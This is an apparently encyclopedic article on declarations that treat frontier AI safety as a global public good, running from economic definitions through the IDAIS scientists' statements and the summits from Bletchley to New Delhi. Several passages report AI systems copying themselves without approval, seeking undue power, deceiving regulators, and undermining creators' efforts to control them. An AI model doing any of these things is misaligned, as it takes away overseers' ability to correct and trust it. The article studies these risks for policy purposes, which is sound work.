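# Frontier AI Safety as a Global Public Good in International Declarations

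## What it means to call AI safety a global public good

AI safety covers measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. A global public good is a benefit that reaches people in all or most countries, such as the eradication of a disease. Since 2022, civil-society commissions, scientists and governments have issued declarations that present the dangers of advanced AI as common to all countries, and some signatories have called AI safety a global public good. The discussion centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies in a few countries build these systems, but a serious failure could harm people in all the others.

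The term "public good" comes from economics, where it has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. An economist would call a school meal a private good even if it serves the public and taxes pay for it.

### Public goods, national and global

A public good has two properties. It is non-rival: one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else. It is also non-excludable, which means that nobody can shut others out of it, or only at a prohibitive cost. Paul Samuelson described non-rivalry in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability a few years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry. Crossing the two properties gives four types of good:

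| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a sandwich | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool good: fish in the sea | Public good: a fireworks show |

In *Public Goods*, the economist Cowen uses a fireworks show to explain why markets supply too little of such goods. People can watch from their windows, so the organiser has no way to charge them. Even if the show is worth ten dollars to each neighbour, few will pay, and it may never take place. Economists call it free riding when people enjoy a good that others pay for.

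A good can move from one type to another while staying physically the same. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude people. Law matters as much as technology. Land is a private good mainly because courts enforce the owner's right to it, since a fence alone keeps out few determined people. The same applies to an AI model, which its developer can keep behind a paid interface or publish for anyone to download.

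Kaul and Mendoza, in *What are global public goods?*, define global public goods as public goods whose benefits or costs potentially extend to all countries, people and generations. Global Policy Forum, an organisation that monitors the United Nations, gives the eradication of smallpox as the model case. Eradicating the disease benefited everyone alive at the time and everyone born later.

A government can overcome free riding within its country by taxing everybody. No authority can tax countries in the same way, and under international law a state generally takes on new obligations only by consent. A state that pays for a global public good alone therefore bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, while states that pay nothing get the same protection. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Nordhaus (2015) argued that no market or government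 mechanism deals effectively with global public goods. He was discussing climate change, and his main example was the failure of the Kyoto Protocol.

Non-excludability also means that nobody can opt out. Citizens all live with the level of national defence their government provides, whether they want more or less. If AI safety is a public good, countries with no frontier developers will live with whatever level of safety the leading countries produce.

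### Common security

Alongside the idea of a public good, these declarations often include "common security", the idea that a state is safe only when its adversary also feels safe. In 1980 the Swedish politician Olof Palme assembled an independent commission of fourteen public figures, including Americans and Soviets, to study disarmament. Their 1982 report introduced the term.

The reasoning is that a country cannot obtain lasting security through its own military decisions alone, because its security depends on how its potential adversaries act and react. This argument appears in the summary of *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a conference volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The commission contrasted this approach with nuclear deterrence, in which each side relies on its power to destroy the other. *Common Security 2022*, the Olof Palme International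 Center's report for the commission's fortieth anniversary, kept the same contrast. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* page puts it most briefly, as "security with" the other side rather than "security against" it.

Common security is a relation between adversaries, so the term has no meaning without one. Publicness is a property of a benefit and doesn't depend on there being an adversary. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects a country whether or not its neighbours trust it. Public goods and common security also fail for different reasons. Public goods run short because countries leave others to pay for them. Common security breaks down when one side arms out of fear and frightens the other into arming, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. More money may fix a shortage of public goods, but it doesn't resolve the security dilemma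 and can make it worse.

A public good within one country can make another country less secure. National defence is the textbook example of a public good, because an army that protects one citizen protects the rest too. But Long and Woolley (2009) point out in *Global Public Goods* that one nation's military spending may reduce its neighbour's security.

Similarly, a state might pay for AI safety research, publish all of it, and still alarm its rival by building AI systems for cyberattack. Two rivals might also agree to delay a dangerous system without adding to safety knowledge. The ideas overlap in one respect, since an agreement that calms two rivals also makes third countries safer, and for those countries the calm is a public good.

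### Three claims about AI

People who write about AI in terms of global public goods often conflate three claims: that the risk is shared, that safety is a public good, and that AI itself is or ought to be one. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to distinguish them. Its sixteen authors come from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI and Tsinghua University.

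The claim that **AI risk is shared** means that an accident or an act of misuse in one country could hurt people in others. It leaves open who should act and who should pay. Blomquist and colleagues observe that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries while the consequences fall on everyone, and they worry that talk of a collective good could make the leading developers and states less accountable. A shared risk also does not always call for a public remedy. For example, many countries face AI-assisted attacks on their power grids, but a government that hardens its own grid mainly protects its own citizens.

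**AI safety is a public good.** This claim is about a benefit, and it is stronger. If it is true, markets will supply too little safety, because a developer pays the full cost of a precaution but captures only part of its value. Individual states will also supply too little, for much the same reason. Blomquist and colleagues think that many parts of AI safety fit the definition. Methods for testing a model or understanding its internal workings tend to spread once someone finds them, and a lower chance of catastrophe protects people far beyond the country that achieved it. Computing power, research money and specialised staff do not fit the definition, because they are both rival and excludable.

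How well the claim holds up depends a good deal on how abstractly it is stated. Long and Woolley made this objection to the whole literature on global public goods, years before anyone applied it to frontier AI. They wrote that everyone can enjoy health at once, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at the same time. Health looks like a public good because it is an abstraction, whereas health care is concrete, rival and excludable. Similarly, a world without AI catastrophes is plainly a public good, but an hour of a skilled evaluator's time is not.

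Advocates also differ on what the good is. Blomquist and colleagues list seven candidates, including controllable systems, shared scientific understanding, the capacity to govern AI, and human autonomy. Two others, fair access to the means of developing AI and systems that serve humanity's interests, concern AI itself more than safety.

Long and Woolley concluded that the concept of a global public good works better as rhetoric than as analysis. That is a serious criticism for an economist who wants to measure undersupply, but it matters less for a study of declarations, where the dispute is about the effect of the rhetoric.

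**AI itself is, or should be, a public good.** This third claim is about access to the technology. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so the model is non-rival, although the chips and electricity that run it are rival. But people can easily be excluded, since a company can refuse customers and a government can restrict exports. Blomquist and colleagues cite the Biden administration's January 2025 moves to limit transfers of AI technology as a challenge to the view that AI is a global public good. The claim is mostly false as a description of the most capable commercial models, but it makes sense as a demand because, as Kaul and Mendoza argue, whether a good is public and global is usually a policy choice.

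The demand for access can also conflict with the case for safety. Treating AI as a public good means spreading its capabilities widely, while some safety measures work by keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Blomquist and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "safety-capability paradox", in which a better understanding of a model's internals may improve oversight but also help someone build a riskier application. Poorer countries also have reason to be suspicious of safety requirements, which could slow their access to the technology. Delegates can avoid resolving these conflicts by endorsing both access and safety in one text without saying which takes priority.

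### Declarations and why states prefer them

States endorse a nonbinding declaration politically, but it creates no obligation under international law, so no court can order a state to comply with it. The line between such declarations and treaties is not always clear. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, has been discussing which indicators distinguish the two and what legal effects a nonbinding agreement might still have. By June 2026, its drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, according to *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, by the committee's chair (Fife, 2026).

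The political scientist Lipson (1991) gave the standard account of why governments choose informal agreements. Such agreements can be made quickly and with little publicity. They do not need ratification, the domestic approval (often a parliamentary vote) that a treaty usually requires. Governments can also revise or abandon them more easily as circumstances change, which is attractive for a technology that changes within months. Informal agreements can still address major subjects, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis by an informal understanding.

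Informal agreements are less credible than treaties, so a government's signature on a declaration is weak evidence of what it intends to do. Lipson explains that states use treaties to stake their national reputation on a promise, while an informal agreement leaves more doubt about what anyone promised. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states prefer weak forms. International law offers few means of enforcement, so states already struggle to make their promises believable, yet they often leave out the monitoring and dispute settlement that would help.

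The texts on AI fall into four families:

- Civil-society organisations, including peace groups and trade unions, revived the language of common security in 2022 and applied it to new military technologies.
- Scientists from China and Western countries have issued joint statements on extreme risks from AI, most prominently through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
- Governments have signed declarations at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026.
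- China's government has its own vocabulary, in which AI is an "international public good".

Strictly speaking, only governments can sign a nonbinding declaration. Statements by commissions and scientists don't commit any state to anything, and they can change policy only if officials adopt them.

### A test of changed behaviour

A working test of whether such language changes what states do is whether a state takes on a burden that it would not have accepted without the declaration. The harder part is showing that the state would not have acted anyway. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state may supply part of a global public good for its own reasons, whatever others contribute, so a safety policy that follows a summit may not result from it. Better evidence would be a plan that did not exist before the declaration, officials who cite the text when they justify the burden, or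 a difference between signatories and similar states that did not sign.

Changed behaviour comes in four grades, roughly in order of cost:

1. **Words repeated.** Officials use the phrase again in later speeches and agreements. This costs next to nothing and fails the test by itself, though it may prepare the ground for something more.
2. **Institutions founded.** A government pays for a new body, such as an AI safety institute that tests advanced systems. The expense is real but modest, and developers may remain free to do as they like.
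3. **Rules imposed at home.** A government places enforceable duties on its own companies, and accepts their opposition and perhaps some loss of competitiveness.
4. **Restraint towards rivals.** A state forgoes or delays an AI capability, deployment or advantage that it could have had, at the risk that its rival will not do the same.

An institute that publishes its findings supplies a public good in the textbook sense, and its government can fund it without trusting anyone else. Common security requires restraint, which is much harder to provide because the value of restraint to each side depends on what the other side does next.

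## What civil society and scientists declared, from Common Security 2022 to the AI safety dialogues

AI was only a small part of the 2022 revival of common security. A year later, a group of Chinese and Western computer scientists began issuing joint statements solely about AI.

### Common Security 2022

The Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation jointly published *Common Security 2022*. The idea came from a conversation in February 2020 between Anna Sundström, the Palme Center's secretary general, and Philip Jennings, co-president of the Peace Bureau. The organisers had little money and few staff. They held seven public webinars, including one on cyber and technological threats to peace, and recruited an advisory commission of eighteen people. Its members included Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand,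 Jan Eliasson, a former deputy secretary-general of the United Nations, Alexey Gromyko of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the Chinese nuclear policy specialist Tong Zhao. The commission had no AI researchers. According to a footnote, its members do not necessarily share all the views in the report.

Russia invaded Ukraine while the organisers were finishing the text. They called the invasion a catastrophic breakdown in common security and set out six principles:

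1. All people have a right to human security, meaning freedom from fear and from want.
2. Peace depends on trust between nations and peoples.
3. Common security requires nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons and lower military spending.
4. The world's problems call for global and regional cooperation and the rule of law.
5. Dialogue, conflict prevention and confidence-building must replace force as a way of settling disputes.
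6. Regulation and international law must extend to new military technologies, including those in cyberspace, outer space and "artificial intelligence".

The organisers put the quotation marks in the sixth principle themselves and did not explain them. They discussed AI further in a passage on militarisation, where they argued that nobody can rely on an algorithm to identify a legitimate military target or follow humanitarian law, and that killing without human control violates both law and morality. They also worried that automation shortens the time for a decision, so a false alarm may go undetected until the weapon has hit.

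Common Security 2022 calls on states to prohibit autonomous weapons and automated command of nuclear weapons, and to ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. These recommendations treat AI as a weapons problem. The report does not consider that a general-purpose system might escape its developer's control, or that a civilian might use one to cause a disaster. It was written in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and lists nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as existential threats. A restatement that Global Policy Forum published in 2023 opens with an updated list, which adds poverty but still leaves out AI.

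The organisers also did not call AI safety a public good. The words "global public goods" appear in an annex of useful documents, in a quotation describing *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN secretary-general. The quotation has nothing to do with AI.

The 1982 principles are in some ways more relevant to the present dispute over frontier AI than the 2022 list. Palme's commission declared that no country can attain security through military superiority, and that states need to show restraint in how they express national policy. Either principle could apply to governments competing for a lead in AI, and the 2022 list has no direct counterpart to them.

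The organisers acknowledged that governments had mostly neither adhered to the original report's ideas nor acted on its recommendations, which included a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe and a ban on anti-satellite systems. Its vocabulary had more influence. Mikhail Gorbachev cited common security in March 1986, and Hans Dahlgren, who had worked for Palme's commission, recalled that Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan later discussed disarmament in almost the same words and came close to abolishing nuclear weapons. Barry Blechman, an American expert who also worked for the commission, remembered that arms control groups in the United States welcomed the 1982 report, while the press and the political establishment were much less enthusiastic.

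Both men were looking back forty years at work they had helped produce, so their memories are weak evidence that the commission influenced anyone. Even if the two men are right, Reagan and Gorbachev may have used the commission's language because they already wanted to negotiate.

### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of a few days at which scientists and governance experts agree on a joint statement. Four computer scientists convened the first: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, runs the series. It takes no money from AI companies, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI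 Safety*.

The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full statement in English and Chinese. The English version includes the sentence "AI safety is a global public good", nearly a year before the Venice statement put the phrase in its title. The signatories added that public and private money should support safety and that researchers should share advances widely. Their use of the term is close to the economist's because it covers both who pays and who benefits.

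The Chinese version of the sentence instead calls AI safety a "common interest" of the whole world, which implies nothing about funding or free riding. Chinese signatories did not sign the stronger claim in their own language until the 2024 Venice statement, whose Chinese version uses the standard economic term for a global public good.

The nineteen people who signed at Ditchley Park also made demands that recur in later statements. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They proposed red lines and called for any system that crossed one to be shut down, along with every copy of it. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

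At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists wrote out the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, and describes the list as incomplete:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
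- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because regulators cannot enforce a limit if a system can hide its violations. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave plenty of room for dispute. The signatories recognised part of this problem and called for ways to make the limits measurable before any system came near them. They would require developers to show through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would stay within the limits.

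They also wanted an international audit of each country's AI rules, with access to global markets depending on the result. The Beijing text does not contain the phrase "public good". The signatories based their argument on shared danger and on a comparison with the Cold War, when, they wrote, scientists and governments worked across borders to help avert nuclear catastrophe.

### The Venice statement

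The third dialogue, in September 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). It argues that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". This inference also requires that a precaution in one country protects people in others, because a shared risk does not by itself make safety a public good. The statement comes close to stating this premise when it says that loss of control over advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

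They asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their wider competition over AI capabilities. They then made three proposals.

Under the proposal on emergency preparedness, every state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to serious AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures: registration of models, disclosure to the authorities, contingency plans, and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. States could penalise those that did not comply, for example by restricting their access to markets. Such penalties would partly address free riding, where a country that contributes nothing still benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe.

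Under the safety assurance framework, the amount of scrutiny would depend on what a model can do. Models below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already do. This is a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and for the most capable models a state could require outside experts to approve the safety case before training or deployment continued. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks would shut a model down if someone used it outside its intended environment.

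The remaining proposal was for global funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification. The signatories wanted these funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Researchers would develop ways for a state to check a company's test results and, later, other states' claims about their own systems, including their declarations of large training runs. Possible tools range from independent audits to mechanisms built into AI chips.

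Verification research is the part of the Venice programme that best fits the textbook definition of a public good, since anyone can use a published method. It would also help with common security, because rivals who can check each other's promises have less to fear from each other. The safety assurance framework is less obviously a public good. It would have each government place costly duties on its own companies, and a government may hesitate if its rivals do not do the same.

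The signatories wrote that, in the longer term, states should build an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose catastrophic risks. This was their most demanding idea, but they gave it only a sentence or two. It would require restraint by the leading countries, and the signatories did not say who would decide which models were too dangerous or what would happen if one of those countries refused.

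### Shanghai and London

By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists treated deception as a present danger rather than a future one. They wrote, with examples, that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted governments to require safety evaluations from developers and to monitor advanced models before and after release. They called again for red lines, this time with verifiable compliance, and proposed an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protections afterwards.

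The meeting took place alongside the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai. In its *Special Edition* on the conference, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that this "Shanghai Consensus" was signed and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory, discussed AI safety in private meetings.

A fifth dialogue followed in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories called on states to recognise a "common threat" from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse. They warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would be able to use some cyberattack capabilities now limited to states. They thought biological risks would follow soon after. Their priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards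 on frontier models and build the capacity to evaluate them.

This framing is narrower than the Venice one and probably easier for rival governments to accept. If the attacker is a criminal or terrorist group, the United States and China can be on the same side without either trusting the other's military. But agreeing to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties does not commit governments to limit their own. The signatories did acknowledge the larger problem, describing events in the cyber domain as a warning about biological risks and the possible loss of control over AI.

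### The signatories and their governments

Most of the people who signed these statements are professors, and their influence on policy depends on personal connections. Several have held official roles. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Venice, Beijing and Shanghai. Two Singaporeans held official posts when they signed in Venice: Ong Chen Hui at the government's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam at the country's AI safety institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the first three statements and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI.

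Bengio is unusual in also having an official role, as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Governments therefore listen to him officially, but this does not commit them to anything he signs elsewhere.

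Most company signatories come from China, including the founder of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and a co-founder of Stepfun. From American companies, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, signed in Shanghai. Nobody on the lists for the first four dialogues, collected in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has a stated post at OpenAI, Google or Meta. The scientists' public commitment to red lines carries less weight when so few of the people building the leading American systems have joined it.

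The political contacts were similarly uneven, and the dialogues seem to have worked better as a channel to the Chinese government than to the American one. The scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers wrote that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. In Venice the scientists presented their statement to policymakers and former heads of state. The organisers' account of the first four dialogues mentions no comparable meeting with senior American officials, and no serving American official signed.

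It is harder to establish whether those contacts changed any policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that hosted the Safe AI Forum at the time, quoted Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in drawing up policies and regulations. However, Zhang is one of the four conveners, and he did not name any regulation.

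There is somewhat better evidence that scientists can influence institutions in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, to years of work by well-placed experts, beginning with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. That history included participation in the Bletchley summit and in a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Chinese experts who take part in international declarations can apparently promote AI safety at home as well. But this does not show that the text of any particular IDAIS statement had an effect, since the same people were also lobbying in other ways.

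### Safety as the good, or AI as the good

In July 2024, two months before the Venice signatories met, Chinese academics published a report with the same claim in its title, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, that safety is the public good. Specialists who write on the subject also know one another. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the Shanghai statement and co-wrote the study by Blomquist and colleagues, so repeated use of the phrase does not mean that many groups arrived at it independently.

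The UN's advisory body published its own report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. UN diplomats have since applied the language of public goods to AI itself. In July 2026 the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired it, said that countries must start "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). His conditions were safety by design and meaningful human oversight. Tammsaar was speaking about access to AI, whereas the Venice signatories treated safety as the benefit everyone should share. Bengio has since joined the two ideas in the title of an essay, "Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk".

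The consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals, help explain the difference. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Scientists and diplomats may therefore be asking for different things when they talk about a global public good, and many governments have more reason to endorse the diplomats' version.

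### What passed from common security to the AI statements

The statements from Ditchley Park, Beijing and Venice mention neither Palme nor common security, and none of the eighteen people on the 2022 advisory commission signed at any of the first four dialogues. The two groups' demands also differed. The scientists did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the peace groups did not call for limits on general-purpose AI. Their demands were most similar on cyberattacks. The peace groups wanted nuclear command systems to be off limits to cyberattacks, and the scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious ones by itself.

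The AI scientists drew on the Cold War example of cooperation between scientists from rival blocs. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places the dialogues in the tradition of the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so his account roughly reflects how the hosts saw themselves. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control, and the president of Pugwash, Sergio Duarte, sat on the 2022 commission. The peace groups and the AI scientists thus both have roots in the manifesto, but there is no sign that the scientists took their ideas from Palme.

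One of Palme's principles has a close parallel in Venice. The 1982 commission wanted governments to avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events, so that a dispute elsewhere would not stop the talks. The Venice signatories wanted to protect work on AI safety in the same way. They did not adopt Palme's central idea of seeking security together with an adversary, and their exception for safety work left the race for more powerful systems unchanged.

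## What governments signed, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, shortly after the scientists at Ditchley Park declared, in English, that AI safety is a global public good. Between then and February 2026, governments agreed on eight main texts about AI, five at summits and three at the United Nations. Both the wording and the list of countries willing to sign changed a good deal.

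### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories wrote that the most advanced models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", which could come from people misusing the models or from models not following human intentions. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do.

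They also described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and concluded that countries should address them through cooperation, a fairly pure example of shared-risk framing.

The words "public good" occur once, where the governments resolve to support a network of research on frontier AI safety that would supply the best available science "for policy making and the public good". Here the term means the general welfare. Published research is also a public good in the economist's sense, so the governments were promising to support one, although they didn't use the term that way.

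The Bletchley Declaration requires little, if anything, of governments. The signatories planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies. They qualified these plans with "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice. On frontier risks, for example, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The only date in the text is for the next meeting, in 2024.

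On the second day, a smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies and discussed working together to test the companies' models, according to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among the ten countries.

### Seoul

The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI" and drew the modest conclusion that more countries and groups should take part in discussions of AI governance. They did not mention catastrophic harm. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and in an annex they listed steps towards joint safety research that they "may" take.

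Ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed on a longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with the leaders' texts. Compared with the Bletchley signatories, the list added Mexico and New Zealand but lacked Brazil, China and Ireland. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its reasons are unclear.

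The ministers wrote of "severe" risks instead of catastrophic ones, which is a weaker word, but they were much more specific about what it covered. A model could pose a severe risk by giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating itself without explicit human approval.

Three of the five red lines that scientists had drawn in Beijing two months earlier, those on weapons, deception and self-copying, address much the same risks that the ministers described. This does not prove that the ministers borrowed from the scientists, since specialists in several countries were discussing these dangers at the time. The scientists also took a much stronger position. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that crossed these lines, whereas the ministers only described the risk and acknowledged a role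 in managing it.

The ministers did make one promise with a deadline. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The British government described this more firmly in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which refers to nations that had "signed up to developing proposals". Even in the ministers' weaker wording, this was the closest any of the eight texts came to a promise about frontier risk that an outsider could check. The Paris summit statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

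### The United Nations texts of 2024

The United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024. Both resolutions deal only with non-military AI.

The General Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March 2024 without a vote, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The UN meeting summary paraphrases the American representative, who introduced the text, as saying that AI poses "many existential challenges". The draft that the Assembly adopted, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), contains no language that strong. Its list of risks begins with obstacles to the UN's development goals, continues through inequality, discrimination and threats to privacy, and ends with accidents and malicious actors.

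In one clause of the American resolution, the Assembly did call on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. But it did not name any such system or say who would decide which systems qualify, so each government can judge its own case.

China's resolution followed on 1 July. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador described the earlier American measure as "more general" and his own as focused on capacity-building. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) hedges three times in stating that misuse of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". Most of its clauses concern money, training, infrastructure and technology transfer. The Assembly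 did make a verifiable request for a report from the secretary-general on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

Both resolutions favour a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States and China could both endorse that phrase while disagreeing about what it meant in practice. Ten days before the vote on China's text, the US Treasury had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The Chinese ambassador strongly criticised the proposal while thanking Washington for its help with the resolution.

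The third UN text was the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. It covers digital technology generally, again excluding military uses. In *Global Digital Compact*, Gill (2024) wrote that the compact was adopted unanimously and called it the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI. He was the UN secretary-general's technology envoy, so he had some stake in its success.

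In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This comes close to describing AI risks as shared, though it refers to emerging technologies as a whole. The commitments on AI, collected in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, include promoting scientific understanding, making national approaches to governance compatible, helping developing countries and supporting human oversight. Governments also agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, two commitments specific enough to verify.

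The compact is also the clearest guide to what governments mean by "digital public goods", a term that both General Assembly resolutions use. They apply it to open-source software, open data, open standards and open AI models, provided that these respect the law and "do no harm". Governments committed to developing and spreading such models by 2030. A model that anyone can download is closer to the textbook definition of a public good than most AI products are. The same openness worried the scientists at Ditchley Park, who wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies. Governments thus applied the "public good" label to a form of AI that may need safety measures, but not to the measures themselves.

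### Paris

The next summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy of the final statement listing fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted sixty-one countries. China, India and France signed, but the United States and Britain did not, even though Britain had started the series.

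Neither the US nor Britain immediately explained why it had not signed the Paris statement, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed both refusals to concerns about national interests and regulation, without separating the American reasons from the British ones. This is too little evidence to conclude that either government refused because the statement was too strict on safety, especially since it contained very little on safety to object to.

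The only specific risk in the Paris statement is the one to "information integrity", which roughly means the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention catastrophic or severe risk. The signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their own priorities were wider access to AI, jobs, energy use, avoiding market concentration and coordinating international governance. "Digital public goods" appear again, as something a new platform for public-interest AI would support.

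Some of this was concrete. The signatories announced the platform and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, whose head gave 10 April as the launch date. Governments could evidently name an institution or a date for energy or access, but they did not do so for the dangers that had brought them to Bletchley.

China's choices also suggest that dramatic language about risk did not keep it from signing agreements. It signed the Bletchley declaration, which used the word "catastrophic", did not sign the ministers' text in Seoul, and signed again in Paris. The Seoul text differs from the other two mainly in its detail on thresholds, outside evaluations and cooperation between safety institutes. One or all of these may have put China off, but a country's decision to sign can also depend on diplomacy that is not reflected in the wording.

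### New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most signatories of the four summit declarations and discusses danger the least. When India released it, TRT World reported that eighty-six countries and two international organisations had signed. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States and Britain returned as signatories, and China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran also signed.

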